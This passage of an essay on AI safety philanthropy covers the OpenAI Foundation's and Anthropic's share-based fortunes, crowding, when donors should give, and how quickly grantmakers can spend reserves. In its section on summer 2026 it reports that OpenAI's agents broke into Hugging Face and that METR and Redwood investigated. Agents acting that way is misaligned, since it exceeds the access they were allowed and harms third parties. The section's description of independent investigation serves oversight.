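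At Ransohoff's 10% rate, the Foundation would spend about $22 billion a year, more than twenty times what it promised for 2026. Reich's argument about abundance also supports faster spending.

The best argument for holding is that the shares have done very well. The Foundation's stake rose from $140 billion at the end of 2025 to perhaps $275 billion in November, so a $1 billion grant in January used shares that would have been worth almost $2 billion by November. Large sales might also be difficult. OpenAI cut its target for the November round from at least $30 billion to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investor demand, and the Foundation would be offering a similar amount every year. However, investors had bought $122 billion of new shares in March.

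The Foundation can spend a lot and still keep a large stake. If it sold $20 billion of a $275 billion stake each year, the rest would return to its earlier value in any year the shares rose by about 8%. It could also keep control of the company, because it appoints the board through special voting rights that are separate from its ordinary shares. Money it had already given away would be unaffected if OpenAI's shares later halved.

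The Foundation's $167 billion includes $26.8 billion of rights to further shares, which appear to be the warrant OpenAI announced when it restructured. That warrant yields shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, so it can't pay for anything before 2040.

The harder problem is finding projects to fund. Ransohoff calculated that $50 billion a year would pay for six Gates Foundations or 5,000 think tanks the size of the Institute for Progress, which costs about $10 million a year. She thought American philanthropy could absorb the sum, since it already handles $600 billion a year, but that the new donors might not find $50 billion of projects they liked. Berger pointed out that donors could at least replace the 2025 cuts to American foreign aid, which were about $40 billion a year. That would put the money to use, but it wouldn't help a foundation that wants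 to spend on AI.

If the Foundation paid out $500 million in 2026 and doubled that every year, its annual payout would not pass $22 billion until 2032. It could go faster, since $1 billion of approvals is already about 24 times what it gave in 2025. The law may also force it to go faster. Berger suspects that the Foundation, technically a public charity, will eventually become a private foundation and have to pay out 5% a year, which would be about $14 billion at November prices.

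### How much will go to AI safety?

The OpenAI Foundation has announced $100 million for research on disease, $250 million for work on jobs and the economy, and $50 million for the 163 American community groups listed in its *Supporting Communities* (2026). If the $1 billion it approved includes all three, at most $600 million remains for everything else, including its AI resilience programme. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads this work and introduced it in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme covers defences against biological threats and what the Foundation calls AI model safety, meaning independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

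Anthropic says its fund might, for example, help workers whom AI displaces, perhaps by paying particular groups directly. In late October neither organisation had published detailed plans for its fortune, according to the Argentine newspaper La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026). Berger expects historically large increases in giving to AI safety, but he doesn't say how large.

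This share matters to other donors because each dollar achieves less when more money arrives for the same projects, an effect called crowding. In Carol N's example, so much money arrives that a donor who could provide half of this year's funding provides only about 1% later, even after a tenfold gain.

How much a small donor loses by waiting depends on how much of the new money goes to AI safety. The next table assumes that money is equally useful now and later, apart from crowding. It also assumes that the field spends $1 billion a year, about what Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit to AI safety in 2026, and that the new donors have a constant $500 billion. The last two columns show the factor by which a saved dollar has to grow to do as much good as a dollar given before the new money arrives.

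| New donors give each year | Share for AI safety | New money for AI safety | Growth needed if each doubling adds equal good | Growth needed if good follows the square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 2% | $125m | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 1.25% | 10% | $625m | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.25% | 30% | $1.9bn | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| 10% | 2% | $1bn | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 10% | 10% | $5bn | 6 times | 2.4 times |
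| 10% | 30% | $15bn | 16 times | 4 times |

An index fund would make up for the crowding within two years in the top row, but only an investment with extraordinary returns could do so in the bottom row. A donor who thinks the OpenAI Foundation's first year is typical should plan for the upper half of the table, and one who believes Berger's forecast should plan for the lower half.

Anthropic's fund could also grow faster than the company. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic said its board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline, if stockholders approve the plan. If those steps compound, a tenfold rise contains five of them, so the fund could hold 15% of the company instead of 5% and be worth 30 times as much as at the start. A saver who started with the same shares would have only ten times as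 much.

### What will the new donors leave alone?

The new donors will crowd some areas more than others, because they can't or won't fund some kinds of work. The two largest institutions will stay out of elections. Anthropic says its fund won't use any of its shares for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad, and US law bars the OpenAI Foundation from supporting candidates. Anthropic's founders and staff can still give to politics as individuals.

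Work that threatens the companies may have the same problem. Suppose a group wants to audit OpenAI's models and publish whatever it finds. If it takes money from a foundation whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, readers will doubt its favourable findings, and the group may worry about publishing unfavourable ones. It would do better to find donors who own no AI shares. The same goes for groups that campaign for a pause in AI development or help employees report wrongdoing at AI companies.

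A donor who cares most about this kind of work can largely ignore the table. Money for it may remain scarce in 2029, so the choice between giving now and later still depends on lead times, elections and whether takeoff comes first.

### Small donors

Jeff Kaufman, who is building an early-warning system for engineered pandemics, has front-loaded his donations, which means giving more now and less later. He and his wife had given away half of their income since 2014, but in 2025 they drew on their savings and gave 81%. He thinks the next few years are a critical window for AI, and that people who have made money in the boom will soon be giving more. Money spent now can help set up the organisations that will use the new donors' money well.

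Crowding only makes late money less valuable, but on this argument the new fortunes also make early money more valuable. Suppose $1 million helps to start an organisation that later receives $10 million a year from the new donors. If they would otherwise have given that money to projects half as good, the early donor adds as much good as $5 million a year of well-spent money. Even if only one organisation in five succeeds, the early donor breaks even on average after a year. But the new donors have to choose that organisation. Berger expects them to defer to established grantmakers like his well under half the time, so an early donor can't count on a good reputation in effective altruism circles to attract them.

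Kaufman has recently given mainly to politics, which the new institutions can't fund. The argument for giving early, before new money crowds the field, mostly doesn't apply there, so front-loading political donations makes sense only if the political work is itself urgent.

Few donors can match his percentage. His household's net worth still rose 18% after inflation, thanks to retirement savings in the stock market, and he reckoned his family would be in no danger of poverty if AI changed less than he expects. One reader with much smaller savings found the example inspiring but slightly alarming. A donor without that cushion can front-load more modestly by giving three years' planned donations now and nothing for the next two years. If the new money never arrives, that donor has lost two years' investment growth and some flexibility.

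### Foundations

A foundation is large enough to change the field's yearly spending, so it should try to keep that spending even from year to year. Suppose it has $4 billion for AI safety over four years and expects other donors' spending to double each year. The table shows results if the good done grows with the square root of the field's yearly budget and savings earn no return.

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
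|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other donors | $1bn | $2bn | $4bn | $8bn |
| Foundation, spending evenly | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Foundation, levelling the total | $2.5bn | $1.5bn | 0 | 0 |
| Foundation, if money does twice as much good in 2030 | $1.5bn | $0.5bn | 0 | $2bn |

Keeping total spending by all donors level from year to year does 16% more good than the foundation spending its own money evenly. If the foundation is wrong about the new fortunes and other donors' spending levels off at $2 billion a year from 2028, the same plan does only about 3% less good than spending evenly. So a foundation that is unsure about the new fortunes loses little by acting as if they will come.

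The last row shows that a reserve can still make sense despite crowding. If 2030 is crunch time and AI labour makes each dollar do twice as much good, the foundation should keep half its money, even though other donors are spending $8 billion that year. It should keep some money in reserve whenever a dollar in 2030 does more than about 1.5 times as much good as a dollar in 2027, before accounting for crowding. But saving the right amount does only about 7% more good than spending everything in the first two years, so a foundation that doubts it could spend quickly in a crisis loses little by spending early.

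Coefficient Giving is moving in this direction. Berger said in July that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to the expected influx of money. In 2025 it was about a tenth the size of the Gates Foundation. Its AI safety commitments are on course to triple in 2026, which fits that plan, though the dangers it sees in AI progress would justify much of the increase anyway. Berger didn't publish a spending schedule, so outsiders can't tell how much money it plans to hold for later.

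Reich's advice to rich donors gives Coefficient Giving another reason to expand early. He has found that rich people in Silicon Valley want their giving to be highly effective, want to spend it all in their lifetimes, and don't want a large staff. He thinks they can usually have only two of these at once, so he suggests they give to organisations like Coefficient Giving, which pool donors' money and choose the grants. If many new donors take that advice, Coefficient Giving will have far more money to grant in 2028 than in 2026. It can spend its existing funds sooner, since new donations will replace them, and it needs to train grant staff before the new money arrives.

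### Shareholders in AI companies

An Anthropic employee who plans to give to AI safety is one of the new donors whose giving other donors are trying to anticipate. If the employee's shares rise tenfold, so do those of every colleague with the same plan, and crowding may cancel much of the gain in what the employee's donation can accomplish.

The 10% of their shares that staff could sell at once may be the most useful part to give, because a gift in the winter of 2026 reaches projects before most of their colleagues can sell. An employee with $10 million in shares could sell $1 million immediately, give it to organisations that need to hire before the larger sums arrive, and decide about the rest after May.

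About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the company's matching programme, in which the company adds its own shares to those that staff pledge to charity. The match can matter more than the timing, because a one-for-one match doubles the gift. It also makes keeping money for politics harder to justify. The earlier comparison of legal containers showed that a donor with nearly untaxed gains has to believe political giving does about 2.4 times as much good per dollar as charitable giving, and a one-for-one match would raise that to about 4.9.

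Reich suggested that people tempted to leave their money in a donor-advised fund give a substantial share to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, because it can use the money at once. Staff who don't know where to give could follow this advice, and those who want to make AI safer could serve the same purpose by giving to an AI safety grantmaker.

Anthropic's founders face the opposite problem from their employees. On Ransohoff's assumptions and the price at listing, each would have about $20 billion on average to give away. A founder giving 10% a year would spend $2 billion, roughly twice what Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in all of 2026. If founders wait for the field to grow before giving, it may not grow, because smaller donors can't pay for that growth alone. Before they are free to sell their shares, founders could help at almost no cost by publishing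 how much they plan to give each year and to which causes, so that the rest of the field knows which row of the table to plan for.

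## Can grantmakers spend a reserve fast enough?

In several earlier examples, a foundation needs three months to agree on a plan and can then pay out $10 million a month. Funders have published enough about their speed to check those numbers. Some have promised decisions within two days, and others have taken most of a year. The fastest programmes all make small grants, which would make it hard to give away $1 billion in six months.

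### Where the time goes

A funder has to find someone worth paying, judge the proposal, do the legal checks and send the money. The recipient then has to turn the money into work, which usually means hiring.

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, staff typically investigate a grant for one to three months, and senior staff then often decide within one or two weeks. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and for individuals, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for universities abroad. An American nonprofit therefore waits about two to four months in all, at least half of it for the investigation, and a foreign university waits about four to six months.

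Spending a big reserve would require complex and multi-year grants, which usually take four to six months to investigate. The money would arrive after five to seven months in total, probably too late for a six-month window.

Urgent grants can go faster. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, said it could investigate a small or time-sensitive grant, or one to an organisation it knew well, in a week or less. But its team that funded work to build up the catastrophic risk field told applicants that grants staff generally needed at least five business days to process a payment, even in an emergency. The best case is therefore two to three weeks.

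Legal checks rarely stop a grant. Coefficient Giving passes its recommendations to a separate funding body, which does its own checks, and more than 99.5% of the grants that reach this stage go ahead. The checks mostly take time, so a funder loses little by doing them before a crisis. Private foundations must also follow a documented process, with its own reporting, whenever the recipient isn't a public charity, according to OpenGrants.

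These figures exclude hiring time. If a recipient needs three months to recruit, a typical grant to an American nonprofit produces its first extra work after five to seven months.

### Decisions in 48 hours

Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen came up with Fast Grants in a five-minute call in March 2020, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023). They wanted to get money to Covid researchers faster than the US government could. They set up the scheme in about ten days and opened it in April. University of Arizona's *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* lists grants of $10,000 to $500,000, with a decision in under 48 hours and payment as quickly as the scientist's university could receive it. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding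 for COVID-19 delivered results* reports that the application took half an hour or less and that a panel of 20 reviewed applications.

Fast Grants received more than 4,000 applications within days. If the 20 reviewers had split them equally and spent 15 minutes on each, every reviewer would have needed 50 hours. The organisers relaxed the deadline to 14 days for a second round of at least $20 million, announced in UC Riverside's *Fast Grants Submissions have Reopened* (2020).

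The founders later surveyed the scientists they had funded. In Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), Cowen reported that 32% thought the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work wouldn't have happened without it. One grant went to SalivaDirect, a spit test from Yale, whose developers couldn't get timely money from their own school of public health despite Yale's endowment of over $30 billion. Recipients have reason to praise a grant, so the true effect was probably smaller. InfluenceWatch, citing the *Washington Post*, reports that several scientists, including infectious disease specialists, also doubted that such hasty review could produce well-designed studies.

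Fast Grants was quick partly because its applicants already had laboratories, staff and a university to receive the money, which let it skip the slowest steps. Its second round also gave priority to work already under way. In a takeoff, a funder could move that fast only by funding people who already work on AI safety.

### How fast are AI safety funders?

The AI Safety Fund is the slowest documented case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, set up the fund with several philanthropists in October 2023. The forum's *AI Safety Fund* page dates the first grants to April 2024, six months later. A second call for proposals, on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents, closed in January 2025, according to an earlier version of that page. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named the winners on 11 December 2025, more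 than ten months after the deadline. It listed 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, that had received more than $5 million. Some of the projects may have received their money well before the announcement.

The fund's administrator, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The handover probably explains part of the delay, but about five months had already passed between the deadline and the announcement.

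The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes both slow and fast grants. Its main grant rounds take six to eight months from launch to recommendations, and it offers speculation grants to applicants who can't wait that long. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* describes about 40 people, 18 of them publicly named, who can each approve grants alone from a budget of around $500,000. A decision can come within a week. According to SFF, most applicants hear back within a few weeks to a month, and the money usually follows in about 20 business days, though extra checks can add one to three months. Jaan Tallinn funds all of these grants.

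Other fast funders publish less. Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", people who choose grants on behalf of donors. In *Find funding fast*, a Manifund founder recalls that the researcher Leo Gao sent him a plan for $10,000 grants and launched the programme the same day. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* describes a pooled fund designed for speed that has raised more than $30 million and committed to over 150 grants, but gives no turnaround times. Longview, which advises large donors, says it can act on urgent opportunities within days. Lightspeed Grants offered to reply within 14 days to applicants who chose its faster track, and within 30 to 60 days to the rest.

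EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in 2026 to replace its Long-Term Future Fund. It started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be under $150,000. Its managers want to be quick, but they declined to promise a specific turnaround time until they were confident they could meet it, and they warned that the first months would be slower.

| Programme | Size of grant | Application to decision | Decision to money |
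|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Grants, first round | $10,000–500,000 | 2 days | Days |
| Speculation grants | Usually under $400,000 | 7–30 days | About 28 days, sometimes 1–3 months more |
| Lightspeed Grants | $5,000–5 million | 14–60 days | Not published |
| Coefficient Giving, American nonprofit | Up to tens of millions and more | 37–105 days | 22 days |
| AI Safety Fund, 2025 | About $450,000 on average | 10–11 months at most | Included |

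Most of these figures are the funders' own targets or rough descriptions. Only the 22-day figure is a measured median, and the AI Safety Fund's interval comes from its published dates.

How much grantmakers can give out matters as much as how quickly they can do it. If everyone who approves speculation grants spent their whole budget in one week, they would give away about $20 million, or 2% of a $1 billion reserve. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*, by the training charity BlueDot Impact, reports 77 grants totalling just over $50,000, or about $650 each. These programmes are useful, but nobody has yet shown that their methods work for grants of $10 million.

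### Fifty grants in six weeks

When FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, a large funder, invited the hundreds of people whose grants from FTX's foundation were in doubt to apply for help. Ajeya Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy for six years without making a grant, and she told 80,000 Hours that she then made about 50 in roughly six weeks.

At that pace, ten people could make nearly 2,200 grants in six months. To give away $1 billion, their grants would have to average about $460,000, just under the Fast Grants maximum. So a fairly small staff could handle the paperwork for a large reserve. But they would also need to find about 2,200 worthwhile recipients, and the Long-Term Future Fund made only about 820 grants in nine years.

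Her six weeks were also easier than a takeoff would be, because FTX's foundation had already found these people, judged their work and chosen them. Even so, Cotra said she couldn't look into any project in depth. Most of Open Philanthropy's decisions in the field at that time depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. That rule is reasonable for a $200,000 grant to an academic, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a new organisation should get $50 million to oversee thousands of AI agents.

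She later tried to build a team to judge research on its technical merits, and found it hard to hire for and manage. For one programme, she thought she might have moved faster alone. Everyone who had run the portfolio she took over had left, some of them for FTX's foundation. A funder that plans to add grant staff when crunch time starts should expect them to slow the experienced people down at first.

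### The summer of 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents had done up to 13 July and was published on 26 August, 44 days later. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reported. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to investigate and set the scope, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and their analysis ran to 91 pages.

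A new grant couldn't have funded this investigation in time. Money from an ordinary two-month grant process begun on 13 July would have arrived in mid-September, after the report was out. The investigators could start because they already worked for METR and Redwood, which are both funded mainly by donations. They took no payment from OpenAI, as noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* notes, although METR disclosed about $400,000 in free API credits from the company. No funder seems to have announced an emergency grant for the investigation, but a small or private one could easily have gone unreported.

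Investigators need access more than money. Three people working full time for six weeks at $150 an hour would cost $108,000, about a quarter of the value of the credits. METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A reserve could pay for the computing, so that investigators don't depend on free credits from the company they are examining. Only the company, or a government that can compel it, can provide that access.

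Organisations responded less well to an earlier event in 2026, Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos. Dozens of AI safety and governance organisations each had to follow the news, decide whether to respond and write something. They duplicated work, missed deadlines and contradicted each other in public, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Founders Pledge then gave $301,600 to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs standing coordination groups for about 130 organisations. That is about $2,320 per organisation, which is cheap if it prevents even a few days of confusion at the next release.

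The two events suggest that the field can study one incident well when a company invites it in. During a takeoff there might be several incidents a month, and the same few experts would be in demand for all of them.

### What a standing reserve needs

The easiest feature of speculation grants to copy is that each decision-maker can approve a grant alone. But a reserve may wait five years, and in that time people can leave and institutions can close. EA Funds wound down the Long-Term Future Fund partly because the fund's identity was so closely tied to the individuals running it, and Meridian closed in the middle of a grant round. The reserve therefore needs a deputy for every decision-maker and a successor for the organisation that sends the money.

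The trigger for releasing the money should specify who declares it and how much it releases. The funder doesn't have to settle on the first day whether a takeoff has begun. A foundation that can pay out only $10 million a month loses no time by releasing one month's money at a time while its staff check the signal. If they find after two months that the alarm was false, the foundation has spent $20 million. Some triggers are dates. Founders Pledge gave $200,000 to Apart Research for a six-month task force to test how well AI systems manipulate people, because the European Union's AI Office was due to gain enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

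Recipients can go through the legal checks years before they need money. Background checks on companies for speculation grants take one to three months, a large part of a one-year crunch time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also can't pay independent researchers unless an established organisation has agreed to receive the money for them. A funder could keep a list of 100 organisations whose tax status and bank details it has confirmed, each with a short plan for what it would do with twice its budget. The funder would have to update the list every year, since a plan written in 2026 to hire 20 engineers might make no sense once AI can do their jobs.

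Funders and investigators can also sign contracts in advance. A standby grant would commit the funder to pay an agreed sum once the trigger is declared, so the recipient could make job offers that day. Investigators could sign access agreements with AI companies before there is anything to investigate. Like advance contracts for AI labour, these agreements would be hard to enforce against a company with something to hide.

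Practicing fast grantmaking costs little if the grants are real. Once a quarter, a funder could give its staff 48 hours to grant $1 million, then have outsiders grade the results a year later. The trustees would learn which steps take longest and how many bad grants result from rushing.

### How much waste is acceptable?

Grantmakers who move fast will make some bad grants. The foundation with a six-month window can spend $60 million if it skips its three months of planning, and $30 million if it doesn't. Skipping is better as long as less than half of the $60 million is wasted, and few rushed programmes would waste more than that. But grants can also do harm, for example by paying for research that speeds up dangerous AI or by backing a clumsy political campaign. If a fifth of the money did as much harm as the same amount spent well does good, another fifth achieved nothing and the rest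 went well, the $60 million would do only as much good as $24 million spent well, so the foundation would have done better to plan first and spend $30 million.

A funder might keep the fast track for grants that would at worst achieve nothing, and send those that could do harm to a slower group of reviewers. The FTX Future Fund had a similar rule. It told applicants that it would probably approve a request under $1 million within a week if it understood the proposal, liked it and saw no potential for major downsides. Some of its decisions took longer than promised.

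The Survival and Flourishing Fund reviews its quick decisions afterwards, and people whose choices look good in hindsight control more money next time. Suppose a decision-maker with a $200,000 budget approves a $50,000 grant. In the next main round, evaluators other than the decision-maker judge that grant. If they think it was worth $33,000 of the round's best spending, and Tallinn chooses to triple the scores that year, the decision-maker gets $99,000 back and has $249,000 to give. If they judge the grant worthless, the decision-maker has $150,000.

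The fund also asks for more information from applicants who want money faster, while Fast Grants asked for less. In a crisis, its method may discourage unusual grants, because it rewards those that later evaluators like, and the feedback could come after crunch time is over. The method isn't designed to catch fraud either, but small budgets and monthly payments would limit the loss from a dishonest recipient to a month or two of funding.

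### Is readiness worth its price?

Suppose it costs a foundation $2 million a year to stay ready to spend a reserve quickly: $1.25 million for five grant staff, $300,000 for a coordination group like Future Matters, and $450,000 for legal work and updates to the list of recipients. That money could instead pay for about seven researchers at $150 an hour. Over five years, the total would be $10 million.

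In the four-factor test, faster payment let the foundation spend 60% of its reserve in a sudden takeoff instead of 30%. For a $100 million reserve, with gradual and sudden takeoff equally likely, this did as much good as $27 million in grants made today. On these assumptions, readiness would do 2.7 times as much good as the research. It would still do more good than the research after ten years of waiting, at a cost of $20 million.

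That result assumes that an unprepared foundation would need three months to agree on a plan. Fast Grants is evidence against this assumption, since its founders set it up in ten days. If an unprepared foundation needed only one month, it would spend 50% of its reserve in the window instead of 30%, and readiness would be worth only $9 million, slightly less than it costs. But Collison and Cowen had advantages that an ordinary foundation lacks, including famous names, rich friends and nobody above them to persuade. They were also making small grants to established laboratories. A foundation with four layers of approval and plans for $50 million grants would probably need closer to three months than one.

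The cost of preparation matters most to small funds. Even on the figures that favour readiness, a $20 million reserve would gain only $5.4 million from the same $10 million of preparation. A reserve would need to be about $37 million to break even. Smaller funders should share one team or leave their money with an organisation that already makes fast grants.

Readiness also costs less than it appears to if the team makes useful grants in the meantime. Staff at Manifund, Longview and the Tactical Opportunities Fund do this all year, which would prepare them for a takeoff without any drills. A foundation could pay to expand one of these programmes instead of building a separate emergency system that it may never use.

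### How quickly can organisations grow?

Coefficient Giving can already commit money quickly. It directed over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024 (*2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026). In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI safety, and at that rate it would commit $2.1 billion in six months. But grantees don't spend commitments at once. The $68 million committed to Epoch AI covers three years, so if Epoch spends it evenly, it will use about $11 million in the first six months. A funder that counts only its commitments will overestimate how much of its reserve it can use in time.

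In a talk, Manifund (2025) called grants "very slow" and described "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to commit first. A reserve can fix that, since its owner doesn't need to wait for anyone. EA Funds thinks the field is short of organisations, not money. There are many courses and fellowships for people but much less support for starting something new, and a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. A funder who expects crunch time in 2028 can fund such pilots now for very little money.

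Established recipients can take much larger sums. EA Funds points to Coefficient Giving's decision to raise its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving could add $825 million in one decision because GiveWell already had staff, methods and a list of programmes that could grow. Most of those programmes help people in poor countries with health and basic needs, and they can often expand by buying more of a proven treatment. AI safety has no recipient like that, although a large grantmaker with many experienced staff could become one.

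A rough calculation shows how much extra money organisations staffed by people might absorb. Suppose the field is spending $1 billion a year when crunch time begins, and its organisations steadily double that rate over the next six months. They would spend $750 million in that time instead of $500 million, so they could use only $250 million of extra money. If the doubling took a year, they could use $500 million over that year. Several funders with reserves would have to share that amount. Anything more would have to go to purchases that don't depend on hiring, such as AI labour or physical supplies, though AI labour also needs people to check it.

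The limit rises with the size of the field. If donors had already built the field up to $2 billion a year, the same growth rate would let it use an extra $500 million in six months. A funder with a $1 billion reserve and doubts about AI labour therefore has a reason to spend part of it before crunch time, even on organisations that are no better than average, because the rest of the reserve will have to go through them.
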